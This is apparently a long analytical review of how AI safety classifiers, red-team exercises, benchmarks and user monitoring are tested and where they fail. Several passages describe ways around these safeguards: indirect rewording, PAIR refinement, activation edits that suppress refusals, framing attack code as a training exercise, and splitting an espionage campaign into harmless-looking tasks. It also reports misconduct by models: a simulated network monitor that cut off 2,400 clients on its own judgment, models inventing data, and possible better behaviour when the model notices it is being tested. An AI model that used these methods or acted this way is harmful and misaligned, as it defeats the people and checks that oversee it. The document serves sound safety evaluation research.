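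They also tried to predict refusals from the attack-like words and statements of authorisation, and scored 0.572, where 0.5 is chance. Predictions from a numerical summary of each request's whole meaning scored 0.827. They conclude that the models react to a general resemblance to harmful content rather than to a list of banned words. However, the published rates imply that only about one request in twenty contained an attack-like word, so these words could not have predicted most refusals, no matter how strongly they affected the requests that contained them.

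The opposite error, in which a filter misses a harmful request because it is mildly worded, matters more for the critics' claim. Karne's test of indirect wording, mentioned earlier, covered 647 harmful requests, each in three versions from indirect to blunt. Models and human annotators checked that all three versions of each request had the same aim. Gemma 4, the model under test, answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. This table gives the results for the four filters that read text, each set to flag 1% of harmless prompts.

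| Filter | Flagged, blunt version | Flagged, indirect version | Recall on indirect requests that Gemma answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 15% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 99% | 40% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 99% | 54% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 76% | 59% | 55% |

To test whether indirect requests are simply milder ones that deserve an answer, Karne graded Gemma's answers against the original requests. Of the 344 requests that Gemma refused in blunt form but answered in a softer one, 297 produced at least one answer that two independent graders both judged harmful. Wording had the least effect on gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons through a written policy before deciding, but that filter also caught the fewest blunt requests.

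Karne then altered Qwen3Guard's internal activations, the numbers that a model computes as it processes text. Adding the average difference in activations between blunt and indirect requests raised the share of requests flagged from 26% to 100%, although the text had not changed. A similar adjustment calculated only from harmless requests raised it to 96%. So the filter was treating bluntness as a sign of harm, even when the adjustment for bluntness came from harmless requests. Karne tested only one filter this way, and presents the finding as consistent with the other results, not as proof.

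How much retraining helped depended on the examples. The figures below are Qwen3Guard's recall on indirect requests that Gemma answered, in data that Karne kept out of training.

| Training data added | Recall | Harmless indirect requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% |
| Harmful requests in all three wordings | 98% | 16.1% |
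| Harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings | 89% | 1.1% |

When all the indirectly worded examples were harmful, the filter learned to treat indirect wording itself as suspicious. Adding harmless examples in the same wording removed most of that error. Karne also tried a common remedy for false alarms, adding safe prompts that resemble harmful ones. When he combined these with the harmful requests in their original wording, recall fell to about 4%, because the safe prompts were indirect and the filter learned to ignore that style. The wording of examples can therefore matter more than their number. His results provide little evidence about the most serious harms, though, because the model that rewrote the requests refused the most sensitive categories, and he left them out.

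### Anthropic's weapons classifiers

Some classifiers cover only the gravest harms, which counts against the claim that developers neglect them. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic's classifiers are for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they have undergone unusually long tests.

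Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, some of them experienced red-teamers, to attack an early version. The company offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that defeats the safeguards on nearly every question in a field. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about such weapons. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail an unguarded model gives, and nobody got more than six in similar detail.

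In one participant's apparent success, the classifier had flagged the harmful answer, but a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the flag. A better classifier would not have prevented this, because the failure came after detection.

The early version refused far more requests than later ones. An improved version focused on chemical weapons raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal per 260 requests. In an automated test, it increased the share of attacks refused from 14% to over 95%. But the 3,000 hours of human attacks were on the early version, so the paper does not show that any one system both resisted such attacks and kept refusals low.

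The successor comes closer to showing this. In the system Cunningham and colleagues describe, a probe screens every exchange. The probe is a classifier that uses the protected model's own activations and takes very little compute. It passes the most suspicious 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, which reads the question and answer together. In a trial on a month of real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. That figure includes any real weapons requests, so the false-positive rate can't be higher.

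Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the same system. They found one serious weakness, which the paper defines as an attack that obtained more than five of eight forbidden answers at half the detail of an unguarded model. No attack obtained all eight. The previous generation had 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 on average, and if the attempts were independent, they would find one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The evidence that the new system is more robust than the old one is therefore suggestive but weak. There is better evidence that the new system is robust in absolute terms without obstructing many users, since few attacks succeeded and few users met a refusal.

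Even with an overall rate of 0.05%, some users may be refused more often than others. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so a chemist should expect more refusals than someone asking for recipes.

### OpenAI's biological and cyber safeguards

OpenAI publishes recall figures for its safeguards on biological and chemical weapons and on cyberattacks. According to OpenAI, a fast classifier in GPT-5.6 first checks whether a message belongs to either area. If it does, a slower model of the same general type as gpt-oss-safeguard matches the reply to a list of threats and blocks high-risk replies. A case that the fast classifier misses never reaches the slower model, so overall recall cannot exceed the fast classifier's recall.

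| Area | Recall on prompts | Recall on replies | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The biology figure is high, especially for a test that OpenAI deliberately made hard. The lower cybersecurity figure fits the difficulty seen in the competition, since attackers and defenders ask for much the same things.

The columns also show that the two checks tend to miss the same cases. If the overall figure counts a case as caught when either check caught it, then 5.2% of biology cases and 19.4% of cybersecurity cases got past both. If the checks failed independently, those figures would be about 1.3% and 5.1%. Karne found the same overlap between monitors from different makers. Of 21 pairs, 15 missed requests together more often than they would have if their errors were independent, so a second filter may add less protection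 than its own recall suggests.

OpenAI gives no false-positive rate beside these recall figures, which makes them hard to judge, because a monitor that flagged everything would have 100% recall. The company estimates that Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones, but acknowledges that they will hinder some harmless users, who can retry their prompts on a less capable model. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports a similar warning from OpenAI that the safeguards on its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, may flag legitimate work by mistake.

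OpenAI lets security professionals who verify their identity apply for looser restrictions, and it initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a group of testers. This avoids relying on a classifier to infer intent from text, which no amount of training can make fully reliable when two people type the same question for different reasons. The approach depends on the quality of the vetting, and it does little for students or volunteers without credentials. OpenAI also says Astra is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in severe scenarios where the danger comes from the context rather than an explicit request, and that it refuses fewer harmless requests.

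### Whose cases, and whose labels

OpenAI employees and specialists in biology and cybersecurity validated the company's test cases. Some cases came from real traffic, others came from the company's investigations of misuse, and the rest were artificial. For the preceding model, GPT-5.5, OpenAI explained that it adds artificial cases to its cyber tests because some important scenarios rarely occur in real use. This mixture is more realistic than a public benchmark, and the expert labels answer the complaint that untrained raters can't judge technical content. But investigators can only contribute misuse that somebody noticed, so the test will lack any method of seeking help that has escaped every tool so far, unless someone happened to invent it for the artificial cases. The recall of 94.8% therefore applies to the kinds of cases OpenAI already knew about.

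Anthropic's human tests are more realistic than a fixed list of prompts because people really tried to defeat the classifiers, but the grading has a different weakness. A model graded the results using its own list of the details a full answer should contain, and Cunningham and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it had at least half as many of those details as an unguarded model's answer. This measures how detailed an answer is, but not whether the instructions would work or whether a novice could follow them. The participants were also seeking a prize for getting answers to eight or ten set questions. An attack that reliably answered only one would not count as a serious weakness in this test, even though someone building a weapon might need only the one step they were stuck on.

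Outside experts have found universal jailbreaks for an earlier two-stage version of Anthropic's system and for OpenAI's cyber safeguards, as both companies report.

Harder tests will not make these tools catch harms they were not designed to detect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 introduced harder safeguard tests because models were nearing the maximum score on the old ones. But the red-team figures for Anthropic's classifiers cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI's recall figures cover only biology and cybersecurity. Neither set of figures applies to requests for help manipulating an election or derailing a train. OpenAI's fast classifier would not flag such a request unless it touched on biology, chemistry or computer security, which leaves only the model's own refusal and any more general filters to stop it.

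## Test sets and red teams: what they look for

A developer who tests a model before release starts from a list of harms, as the designer of a classifier does, so the tests are unlikely to reveal kinds of failure that nobody listed.

### Who writes the list

In the European Union, the list comes partly from law. The EU's AI Act requires companies to test their most powerful general-purpose models for "systemic risk", meaning serious harm that can spread widely through society. A Code of Practice from July 2025 gives guidance on how to comply and names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of the public or important decision-makers; and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down.

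*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes considerable tension during the drafting over whether to concentrate on extreme risks or give other risks equal attention. Extreme risks largely took priority, and the list of four hardly mentions fundamental rights. A company's own list can differ from this one. Microsoft's framework tracks CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy, meaning a model's ability to complete expert-level tasks, including AI research, without help. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores the framework 25% on coverage of the risks known from the research literature, and suggests that Microsoft either add persuasion and loss of control or better justify leaving them out.

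Almost all the harms on these lists are grave, so it would be unfair to say the lists focus on trivial ones. The critics' claim is more plausible at the next stage, when someone has to turn "loss of control" into test questions.

### Counting the questions

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked how well existing tests match the code. They collected 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, mark which of 22 capabilities and tendencies named in the code each question tests. On a sample of 597 questions that human experts also marked, the model found 76% of the capabilities and 83% of the tendencies the experts found. The table shows part of the count.

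| What the question tests | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (to state false things as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capability | 31 |
| CBRN capability | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Ability to evade human oversight | 0 |
| Ability to copy or improve itself | 0 |
| Ability to automate AI research | 0 |

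The count is too weak to support Prandi and colleagues' view that developers are "flying blind" about dangerous capabilities. Most of the six benchmarks are not safety tests. MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, makes up 59% of the total, and the count includes factual questions as tests of hallucination because a model might answer them wrongly. Prandi and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic use SecureBio, a biosecurity test, but left it out of the six. They acknowledge that companies also commission confidential tests from outside organisations.

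Some of the labels also look doubtful. Nearly all the questions labelled as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts. The exam has 1,852 questions with that label, 1,852 labelled for hallucination and 1,855 for unreliable performance. The labelling model seems to have attached the same few labels to most of the exam's hard questions. This explanation is more likely than Prandi and colleagues' conclusion that the exam gives harmful use a high priority.

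When Prandi and colleagues group the labels under the code's four risks, harmful manipulation appears to have 88% coverage, compared with 1.7% for CBRN weapons, 0.8% for cyberattacks and 0.4% for loss of control. But almost all of that 88% comes from questions about hallucination and bias. Only 642 questions, 0.3% of the total, test manipulation itself, so these benchmarks barely test that risk either. The count shows that a company could not rely on these six benchmarks alone to demonstrate that it had assessed the code's risks, as Prandi and colleagues also conclude.

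The review by Yu and colleagues is better evidence about safety testing, because all 210 of its benchmarks concern safety. Yu and colleagues sorted them by how much people already knew about the risk. Of the 210, 170 test known risks with prompts fixed in advance, and 33 search for new examples of risks that people anticipate but do not fully understand. Five cover problems that researchers have documented elsewhere but rarely test as safety issues, such as a model's poorer performance on data unlike its training data. Only two look for risks that nobody had foreseen. Only 72 of the 210 include an explicit description of their own blind spots.

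This supports the complaint that tests rarely find new harms, but it doesn't show that tests focus on mild harms, because a fixed prompt about nerve agents would count among the 170.

### Newer test suites

Public tests now exist for all four of the code's risks. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,188 questions from 19 benchmarks by risk and put them to 18 models. The empty rows in the earlier count therefore no longer reflect what is publicly available, and may never have done so. Coverage is still uneven. Of the 12,039 replies that two judging models both graded, 6,605 concerned manipulation and 550 concerned loss of control. These figures exclude questions with fixed answers, which need no judge. Emmerson and colleagues warn that some harms may be weakly represented or missing.

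They also tested how much a score depends on a question's wording. Because a model may have seen a public benchmark during training, they left the original wording out of the final score and used several variations instead, such as a paraphrase, a change from formal to casual language, or a follow-up asking the model to reconsider. They also placed each request in a simulated workplace, with documents and an earlier conversation. Each model received an average score and a worst-case score, which used only its lowest result on each question.

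The worst-case scores were 15 to 37 points lower than the averages, out of 100. Google's Gemma 4 31B and Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B looked equally safe on average, with almost identical scores of about 72, but their worst-case scores were 50 and 36. Some of the drop is due to chance, because the lowest of several varying results is always below their average, and the drop will be larger for a model whose answers vary more at random. Still, the lowest score is often closer to what a determined user would get, because they can keep rephrasing a request until the model gives a harmful answer.

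Rewriting a question can also change the harm it tests. A human rater compared 96 rewritten questions with the originals and found that 83% still tested the same harm. This was true of 22 of the 24 questions about cyberattacks but only four of the eight about manipulation, which makes the manipulation scores harder to trust than the cyberattack scores.

In a survey of 21 people who tried the resulting website, 20 felt they understood what the scores meant, but only 10 felt they understood what the scores did not represent. Readers may therefore assume that a good score covers harms the suite never tested.

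Some newer test suites divide the most serious harms into narrower categories. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a red-teaming platform for AI agents, has separate CBRN categories for evading arms control, sabotaging the systems that detect and respond to an attack, and using the threat of such weapons to coerce a population. It links each category to EU or NATO policy. A developer who works through such a list is less likely to think only of instructions for making weapons, though the list will still tend to omit harms that no policy document has named.

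### How a red-team exercise works

Red-teamers have more freedom than a fixed test allows, but organisers still decide much in advance. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* reviews 38 exercises with human participants and 190 automated methods, and finds that they differ along thirteen dimensions, including participants' expertise and how they report results.

Organisers first recruit the attackers. Some have used crowdworkers or members of the public, others licensed professionals or security specialists. They have offered fixed pay, prize money or a chance to contribute to AI safety. Who they recruit affects which harms the exercise can find, since a participant without training in chemistry may never think of the dangerous questions in that field.

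In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic instructed human red-teamers to "make the AI behave badly", and Perez and colleagues gave a single sentence of instruction to a model they had trained as an attacker. Later instructions run to more than 500 words. Instructions for people often suggest topics and list forbidden actions. Those for models typically assign a role, such as an expert red-teamer, and often tell the model to ignore ethical limits.

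A human red-teamer reads the system's reply and tries another prompt, and automated attackers can work in a similar way. In the PAIR method, an attacking model writes a prompt, receives the target's reply and a score, and uses both to write a better prompt. The scoring therefore influences the search as well as the final figure. If the scorer recognises insults reliably but can't tell whether a chemical procedure would work, it will guide the attacker more clearly towards insults.

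Human red-teaming sessions last from thirty minutes to two weeks. Automated ones usually end after a set number of attempts or when the search stops improving. A half-hour session with untrained volunteers can reveal a lot about abusive language, but it is a poor test of a weapons project that would take an expert several days to disguise.

At the end, participants may mark each attempt as a success or failure, or a model may give it a numerical score. The published report often contains little more than the success rate, and some reports don't describe the instructions.

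### How instructions change the findings

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* measured the effect of instructions by changing only their wording and keeping the attacker and the method the same. The study started with the instructions from five real exercises, run by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set of instructions for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to a person's autonomy) at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest version named physical harm in general, the middle one named loss of life, and the narrowest asked for instructions for making the poison ricin.

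This produced 45 sets of instructions. An attacking model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 prompts from each set, refined them with PAIR and tried them on five models. Of the 22,500 attacks, about 20,800 gave usable results. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly | 18.3% |
| Harm named in moderate detail | 16.1% |
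| Harm named precisely | 17.3% |
| Short instructions | 18.0% |
| Medium-length instructions | 14.9% |
| Long instructions | 19.2% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm | 15.1% |
| Without a definition of harm | 18.7% |

The researchers deliberately varied the kind of harm and the level of detail, so the evidence is strongest for those effects. They did not vary examples or definitions independently. Each of the five original exercises either had them or didn't, so some other feature of those exercises might explain the difference. The result for length depends on the analysis. Long instructions have the highest rate in the table, but short ones had a higher rate after adjustment for the other factors.

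Switching to a typical different target model changed the odds of a successful attack (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by a factor of about 1.31, and switching to a different kind of harm changed them by a factor of about 1.24. If 17% of attacks succeed at first, increases of that size would raise the figure to about 21% and 20%. The kind of harm therefore mattered nearly as much as the target model, though neither had a very large effect. The four features in the table explained about 6% of the variation in outcomes, and adding the target model, the kind of harm and the source of the instructions raised this to about 10%.

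The results for ricin matter most to the critics' claim. Against GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named physical harm in general and 5.3% when they named ricin. The researchers think that naming such a severe harm triggers refusals that broader prompts avoid. Developers have apparently guarded this model more heavily against a well-known poison, which counts against the claim. But an organiser who wants a high success rate would also have reason to use the broad instructions, and would then learn less about poisons.

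All the attackers were models, and people might respond to the same instructions differently. The main patterns reappeared when the researchers used a more capable commercial model as the attacker and, separately, as the target. They conclude that finding few failures in an area is evidence about the instructions as well as the system, and that reports should publish the instructions or at least describe them.

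### Harms outside the developers' own setting

Automated attackers find more vulnerabilities than people on several standard benchmarks, faster and at lower cost. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, accepts this but disputes the conclusion that human red-teamers are becoming unnecessary. A benchmark covers a fixed set of harms, attacks and settings, which he calls its threat model. An automated attacker can search that set more thoroughly, but he argues that it will rarely reveal that something is missing. He uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the people a test was written for and the people who use the system.

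Two older fields show that tests can be sound for what they cover and still miss failures elsewhere. Academic cryptographers spent years examining the mathematics of codes, but when Ross Anderson studied cash machine fraud in 1993, he found that nearly all of it came from faulty implementation, mistakes in deployment and human procedures. In medicine, manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, mostly on light-skinned people. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

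To see whether AI tests have a similar gap, Gaikwad took 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, a widely used English benchmark, and machine-translated them into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. He gave all the versions to Llama 3.1 8B, and a small safety classifier judged the replies. None of the English requests produced an unsafe reply. The 375 translated requests produced 35 (9.3%), with at least five in each language. Most came from requests that included background text, where the rate was 19%, compared with 4% for requests without it.

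This is decent evidence that an English-only test can miss failures in other languages, at least for this model. The figures are less certain, because no speakers of the five languages checked the translations or the classifier's decisions. The 375 requests are also the same 75 repeated five times, so they provide less information than 375 different requests would. Gaikwad calls the experiment an existence proof and warns against relying on any single percentage.

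The experiment doesn't test the more ambitious part of his argument, that automation can't find a missing category of harm. He translated an existing English list, so the harms were already in it. Once he had decided to add languages, a laptop found the failures in about two hours. This suggests dividing the work much as he recommends, with people from different backgrounds extending the list and machines searching it for failures.

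He also thinks that learning from incidents after release helps developers fill the gaps, and points to a 2023 study in which attacks got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, a far higher rate than he achieved. But incident databases draw mainly on English-language news, so developers may never learn of a harm that no English-speaking journalist reports.

### What an attack success rate measures

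Suppose one developer reports that 40% of attacks on its model succeeded, and a rival reports 10%. The rival's model might be safer, or the rival might have tested it with milder attacks, fewer attempts per request or a stricter definition of success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain when such a comparison is meaningful.

They treat the published rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, in the way that survival in a drug trial is an estimate of survival among patients in general. Three things define that probability:

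- s, the rule for deciding whether a reply is harmful
- D, the range of harmful requests that attackers might make, and how common each one is
- C, the conditions, such as what the attackers know and how much time or computing power they have

Two rates are comparable if the probabilities they estimate are worth comparing and each test measures its probability accurately. Three-year survival on one drug and two-year survival on another would fail the first requirement, however many patients took part. Chouldechova and colleagues say red-team studies often make this kind of mistake.

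The number of attempts is a common cause. Some studies count a request as successful if a single attempt works, and others if the best of many attempts does. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, then the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.02)⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

The same model could therefore have a success rate of 2% in one study and 64% in another. Readers can't convert one figure into the other without knowing how success rates vary across prompts. For example, a second model that always answers 2% of the requests and never answers the rest would have a rate of 2% with either one attempt per request or 50. In an experiment with 100 harmful prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues varied the randomness of a model's replies. The average success rate for single attempts hardly changed except at the highest settings, but the spread of success rates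 across prompts changed greatly.

Two studies can reach different results from identical replies if they define a successful attack differently. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or used the scoring program's.

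They then applied eight scoring methods to the same 1,040 replies from two older Llama models. The replies came from an attack that adds a computer-generated string of characters to each request. One of the researchers also judged every reply by hand and counted 48 successful attacks. The table compares four of the methods with that count, and its last column is calculated from the other two.

| Scoring method | Successes found, out of 48 | Other replies counted as successes | Attack success rate |
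|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for refusal phrases | 41 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 | 45 | 5.6% |

OpenAI Moderation's overall rate is fairly close to the 4.6% from the hand count, but only because false alarms offset the successes it missed. It found barely a quarter of the successes, and it has no category for misinformation, which explains most of its misses. Many of the false alarms were replies that mentioned a bomb or weapon while refusing to help. A plausible overall rate is therefore no evidence that a scorer identifies the right cases.

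The two classifiers at the bottom of the table disagreed about which model was weaker. The HarmBench classifier counted 4.4% of attacks as successful on Llama 2 and 1.9% on Llama 3, while OpenAI Moderation counted 3.5% and 7.7%. The hand count showed hardly any difference between the models. The cutoff for counting an attack as successful also changed the results. When a judging model graded replies from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% if grades of 3 or more counted and 1.3% if only grade 5 did.

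Larger differences appear despite such disagreements. Wan and colleagues also tested an attack that alters a model's internal activations to stop it refusing, and all eight methods gave it a success rate 58 to 91 percentage points higher than the first attack's. A reader can reasonably trust a gap that large and ignore a two-point gap.

The hand count reflects one person's judgment, and its standard for success depends on the severity of the harm. A reply about weapons or hacking counted if it gave steps, even if they would not have worked, while fake news counted only if it could plausibly cause harm. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes success easier in the more serious categories, so a higher rate for weapons than for fake news would not show that the model is more dangerous with weapons.

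### Single messages and longer conversations

Emmerson and colleagues found that models don't always do worse in longer tests, even though single-message tests leave out the ways people wear down a model over a conversation. The table compares average scores for variations on the original question with scores for the same requests inside a simulated workplace. Higher scores are safer.

| Model | Variations on the question | Simulated workplace |
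|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.3 | 88.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 79.8 | 75.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.5 | 66.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.0 | 51.5 |

Of the 18 models, ten scored lower in the simulated workplace than on the short questions, and eight scored higher. A ranking from short tests would understate the differences between models. Gemma is less than a point behind GPT-5.6 Sol on the short questions but 22 points behind in the simulated workplace.

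The number of messages may not be the reason, because the workplace version also gives the model a job description, documents and pressure to finish a task. In one published example, the job description calls the model a "propaganda deployment system", and an invented memo explains whom the propaganda should harm. A cautious model may be more likely to refuse such a request than one without this context, because the memo makes the harmful intent explicit, which real offenders would be unlikely to do.

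A similar problem affects a result that Gaikwad cites from MM-ART, an automated testing method. It found up to 195% more failures in non-English conversations than in single English messages. Both language and length differ in that comparison, so it can't show how much either contributed. A longer conversation also gives the attacker more attempts. If a study counts a ten-message conversation as a successful attack when any reply is harmful, the success rate will rise for the same reason as in the example with 50 attempts, even if the model never becomes easier to persuade. A fair test would allow as many attempts with single messages as in the conversation.

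### Automated auditors

Some newer tools have a model design the whole test. In Petri, an auditing model invents a situation, plays the user for many turns and can simulate software for the tested model to operate. Another model then scores the transcript. This makes it practical to test whether a model follows long lists of rules, which would take a human team months.

Developers of such tools may report how diverse their attacks are or how much they cover. Wan and colleagues found a measure of diversity in 11 of their 76 papers. These measures generally compare the attacks with each other. One of the simplest is Jaccard similarity, which Emmerson and colleagues use to remove near-duplicate questions. For two questions A and B, it is

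J = (number of words in both A and B) / (number of words in either A or B)

if words are the unit of comparison. A low value means that the questions use different words. A hundred requests for insults in a hundred different styles would look diverse by this measure and still concern a single mild harm. More elaborate measures compare meaning instead of words, but they also ignore severity.

Coverage scores count how many items on a list the auditor has tried. An audit that used Petri on Claude models shows their weakness. The auditors divided Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out the model's values and conduct, into 205 testable rules. This document is separate from the rules for Anthropic's weapons classifiers, which are also called a constitution. The auditors tested every rule, but usually in only one conversation each, and a second try might have given a different result.

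The audit found violations in 15% of conversations with Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, and in 2.9% of those with the newer Claude Opus 4.6. Although the rate fell by about four fifths, the worst violation was almost as severe, scoring 9 out of 10 compared with 10 for the older model. In one simulated incident, Opus 4.6 was monitoring a computer network at night and mistook a routine backup for an attack. After three minutes without an answer from its human supervisors, it cut off 2,400 clients. These results fit the critics' suspicion that the gravest failures can remain even as the failure rate falls. The results for Sonnet 4.6, another new model, do not: its rate was 2% and its worst violation scored 6. Both cases are weak evidence, because the audit found only seven violations by one of the newer models and four by the other.

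A second tool, SURF, found violations of some rules that Petri had missed. It mostly caught models inventing data, citations and mathematical arguments. Anthropic's own reports contained further problems that neither tool could detect, including forbidden behaviour while a model operated a graphical interface, vulnerability to instructions hidden in documents, and written reasoning that did not match what the model was doing. Neither tool measured whether a model knew enough to help build a biological weapon. An auditor that judges behaviour in conversation can detect whether Claude breaks a rule about weapons, but measuring how much help it could give requires a different kind of test.

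### What an adaptive search finds

The same audit contains one of the better arguments for red-teaming. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5, the model refused all 150 requests in a fixed test of malicious coding. But by presenting the task as a training exercise, Petri got the model to write about 600 lines of working code for attacking industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment in places such as power stations. The model later acknowledged that it would probably have hesitated more if asked for a direct attack test. The fixed test had missed this grave failure in a listed category. Neither newer model produced a flagged conversation in that area.

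The experiment on instructions is a smaller example. The attacking model's original prompts didn't work, and the researchers got useful results only after PAIR revised them in response to the target models' replies. A benchmark made of the original prompts would have made the target models look safer than they were.

Outside reviewers can also extend the search by bringing their own expectations. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' or developers' work. METR pointed out some instances of misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had not caught, and took them as a sign that there might be more. It rated the ones it knew about as low in severity. METR was also concerned that the model might have recognised when it was being tested in some cases and behaved better as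 a result, which could weaken the findings of both fixed and adaptive tests. It recommended that Anthropic investigate this more deeply.

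## Monitoring of users: from a flag to an action

Once a model is in public use, its developer can monitor what people actually ask and detect misuse that no tester thought of. But the serious cases are scattered among an enormous number of harmless ones, and finding one prevents harm only if someone acts on it.

### The path of a case

A case usually begins with a classifier's flag. Software may then collect the flags from one account so that a reviewer can read them together. The reviewer dismisses the case, closes the account or passes the matter to someone who can inform the police.

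OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes how the company handled users it detected planning to hurt others. It sent their conversations to a small team that was trained in its usage policies and could ban accounts. If the team found an imminent threat of serious physical harm, OpenAI might tell the police. At the time, it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

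Losses at successive stages compound. Suppose a classifier flags 95% of grave cases, reviewers recognise 80% of those, and the company acts on 75% of the ones they recognise. The company then acts on 57% of all grave cases (0.95 × 0.80 × 0.75). A perfect classifier would raise that to only 60%, while perfect reviewers would raise it to 71%.

### False alarms at scale

Suppose, again for illustration, that a service handles a billion messages, of which 100 are gravely harmful. Its classifier has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so it catches 95 of the grave messages and raises about a million false alarms. Roughly one flag in 10,500 is real. At one minute per flag, reading them all would take about 2,080 eight-hour days.

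Cutting the false alarms to 1,000 requires a false-positive rate of one in a million. The developer can reach that rate by raising the threshold, but this usually lowers recall. Suppose the scores of harmless messages follow a bell curve centred on zero, and those of harmful messages follow a curve of the same width centred higher up. Measured in standard deviations, 0.1% of harmless messages score above 3.09 and one in a million above 4.75. If 95% of harmful messages score above 3.09, their curve must be centred on 3.09 + 1.645 = 4.735. The new threshold of 4.75 is just above that centre, so the classifier now misses slightly more than half of the harmful messages.

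| Rule | Grave messages flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 95 | about 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
| Higher threshold | 49 | about 1,000 | 4.7% |
| Two independent checks at the original threshold | 90 | about 1,000 | 8.3% |

The last row, which appears to offer the best trade-off, assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. This is doubtful because Karne found that different monitors tend to miss the same requests, and if one classifier wrongly flags a crime novel, another probably will too.

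Grouping the flags by account can help even more. Suppose the billion messages come from ten million accounts that send 100 each, and the grave ones come from ten accounts that send ten each. If false alarms fall at random, about 1,500 innocent accounts will collect three or more flags, and all ten offenders almost certainly will too. Reviewers would then have about 1,500 accounts to read instead of a million messages. In practice, false alarms cluster, because someone writing a thriller may set off dozens. And an offender who sends every message from a new account will never collect three flags on any one account.

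The data company Snowflake has published results for a detector that reads the whole record of an AI agent's work session to look for cyber misuse. The company reviewed 610 of its own internal sessions that the detector had flagged. It confirmed 21 of them (3.4%), while 561 were authorised engineering or security work, two were possible detections, and 26 needed more context. Even if all 28 open cases were real, precision would be only 8%.

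Reviewing 29 sessions for each confirmed case is manageable for a company with a few hundred flags, but not for a service with a million. The reviews were also laborious, since they covered the original request, the agent's actions, any evidence of authorisation and the outcome. Much of the flagged work involved tasks such as security reviews and permission checks, which use the same steps as an attack. Snowflake, a vendor assessing its own detector, warns that its figures do not represent accuracy in production. They also do not measure recall, because the review covered only flagged sessions.

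### Attacks split into harmless-looking pieces

Grouping flags by account works only if some of the messages score high enough to be flagged. An attacker can split the job into messages that each score too low, like the would-be car thief in Bengio and colleagues' example.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation against roughly 30 organisations, which the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers built software around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to automatically break each intrusion into small technical tasks, such as scanning for a weakness or testing a password, and hand them to separate copies of the model. Each task looked legitimate in isolation. The whole plan existed only in the attackers' software, which combined the results from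 many sessions.

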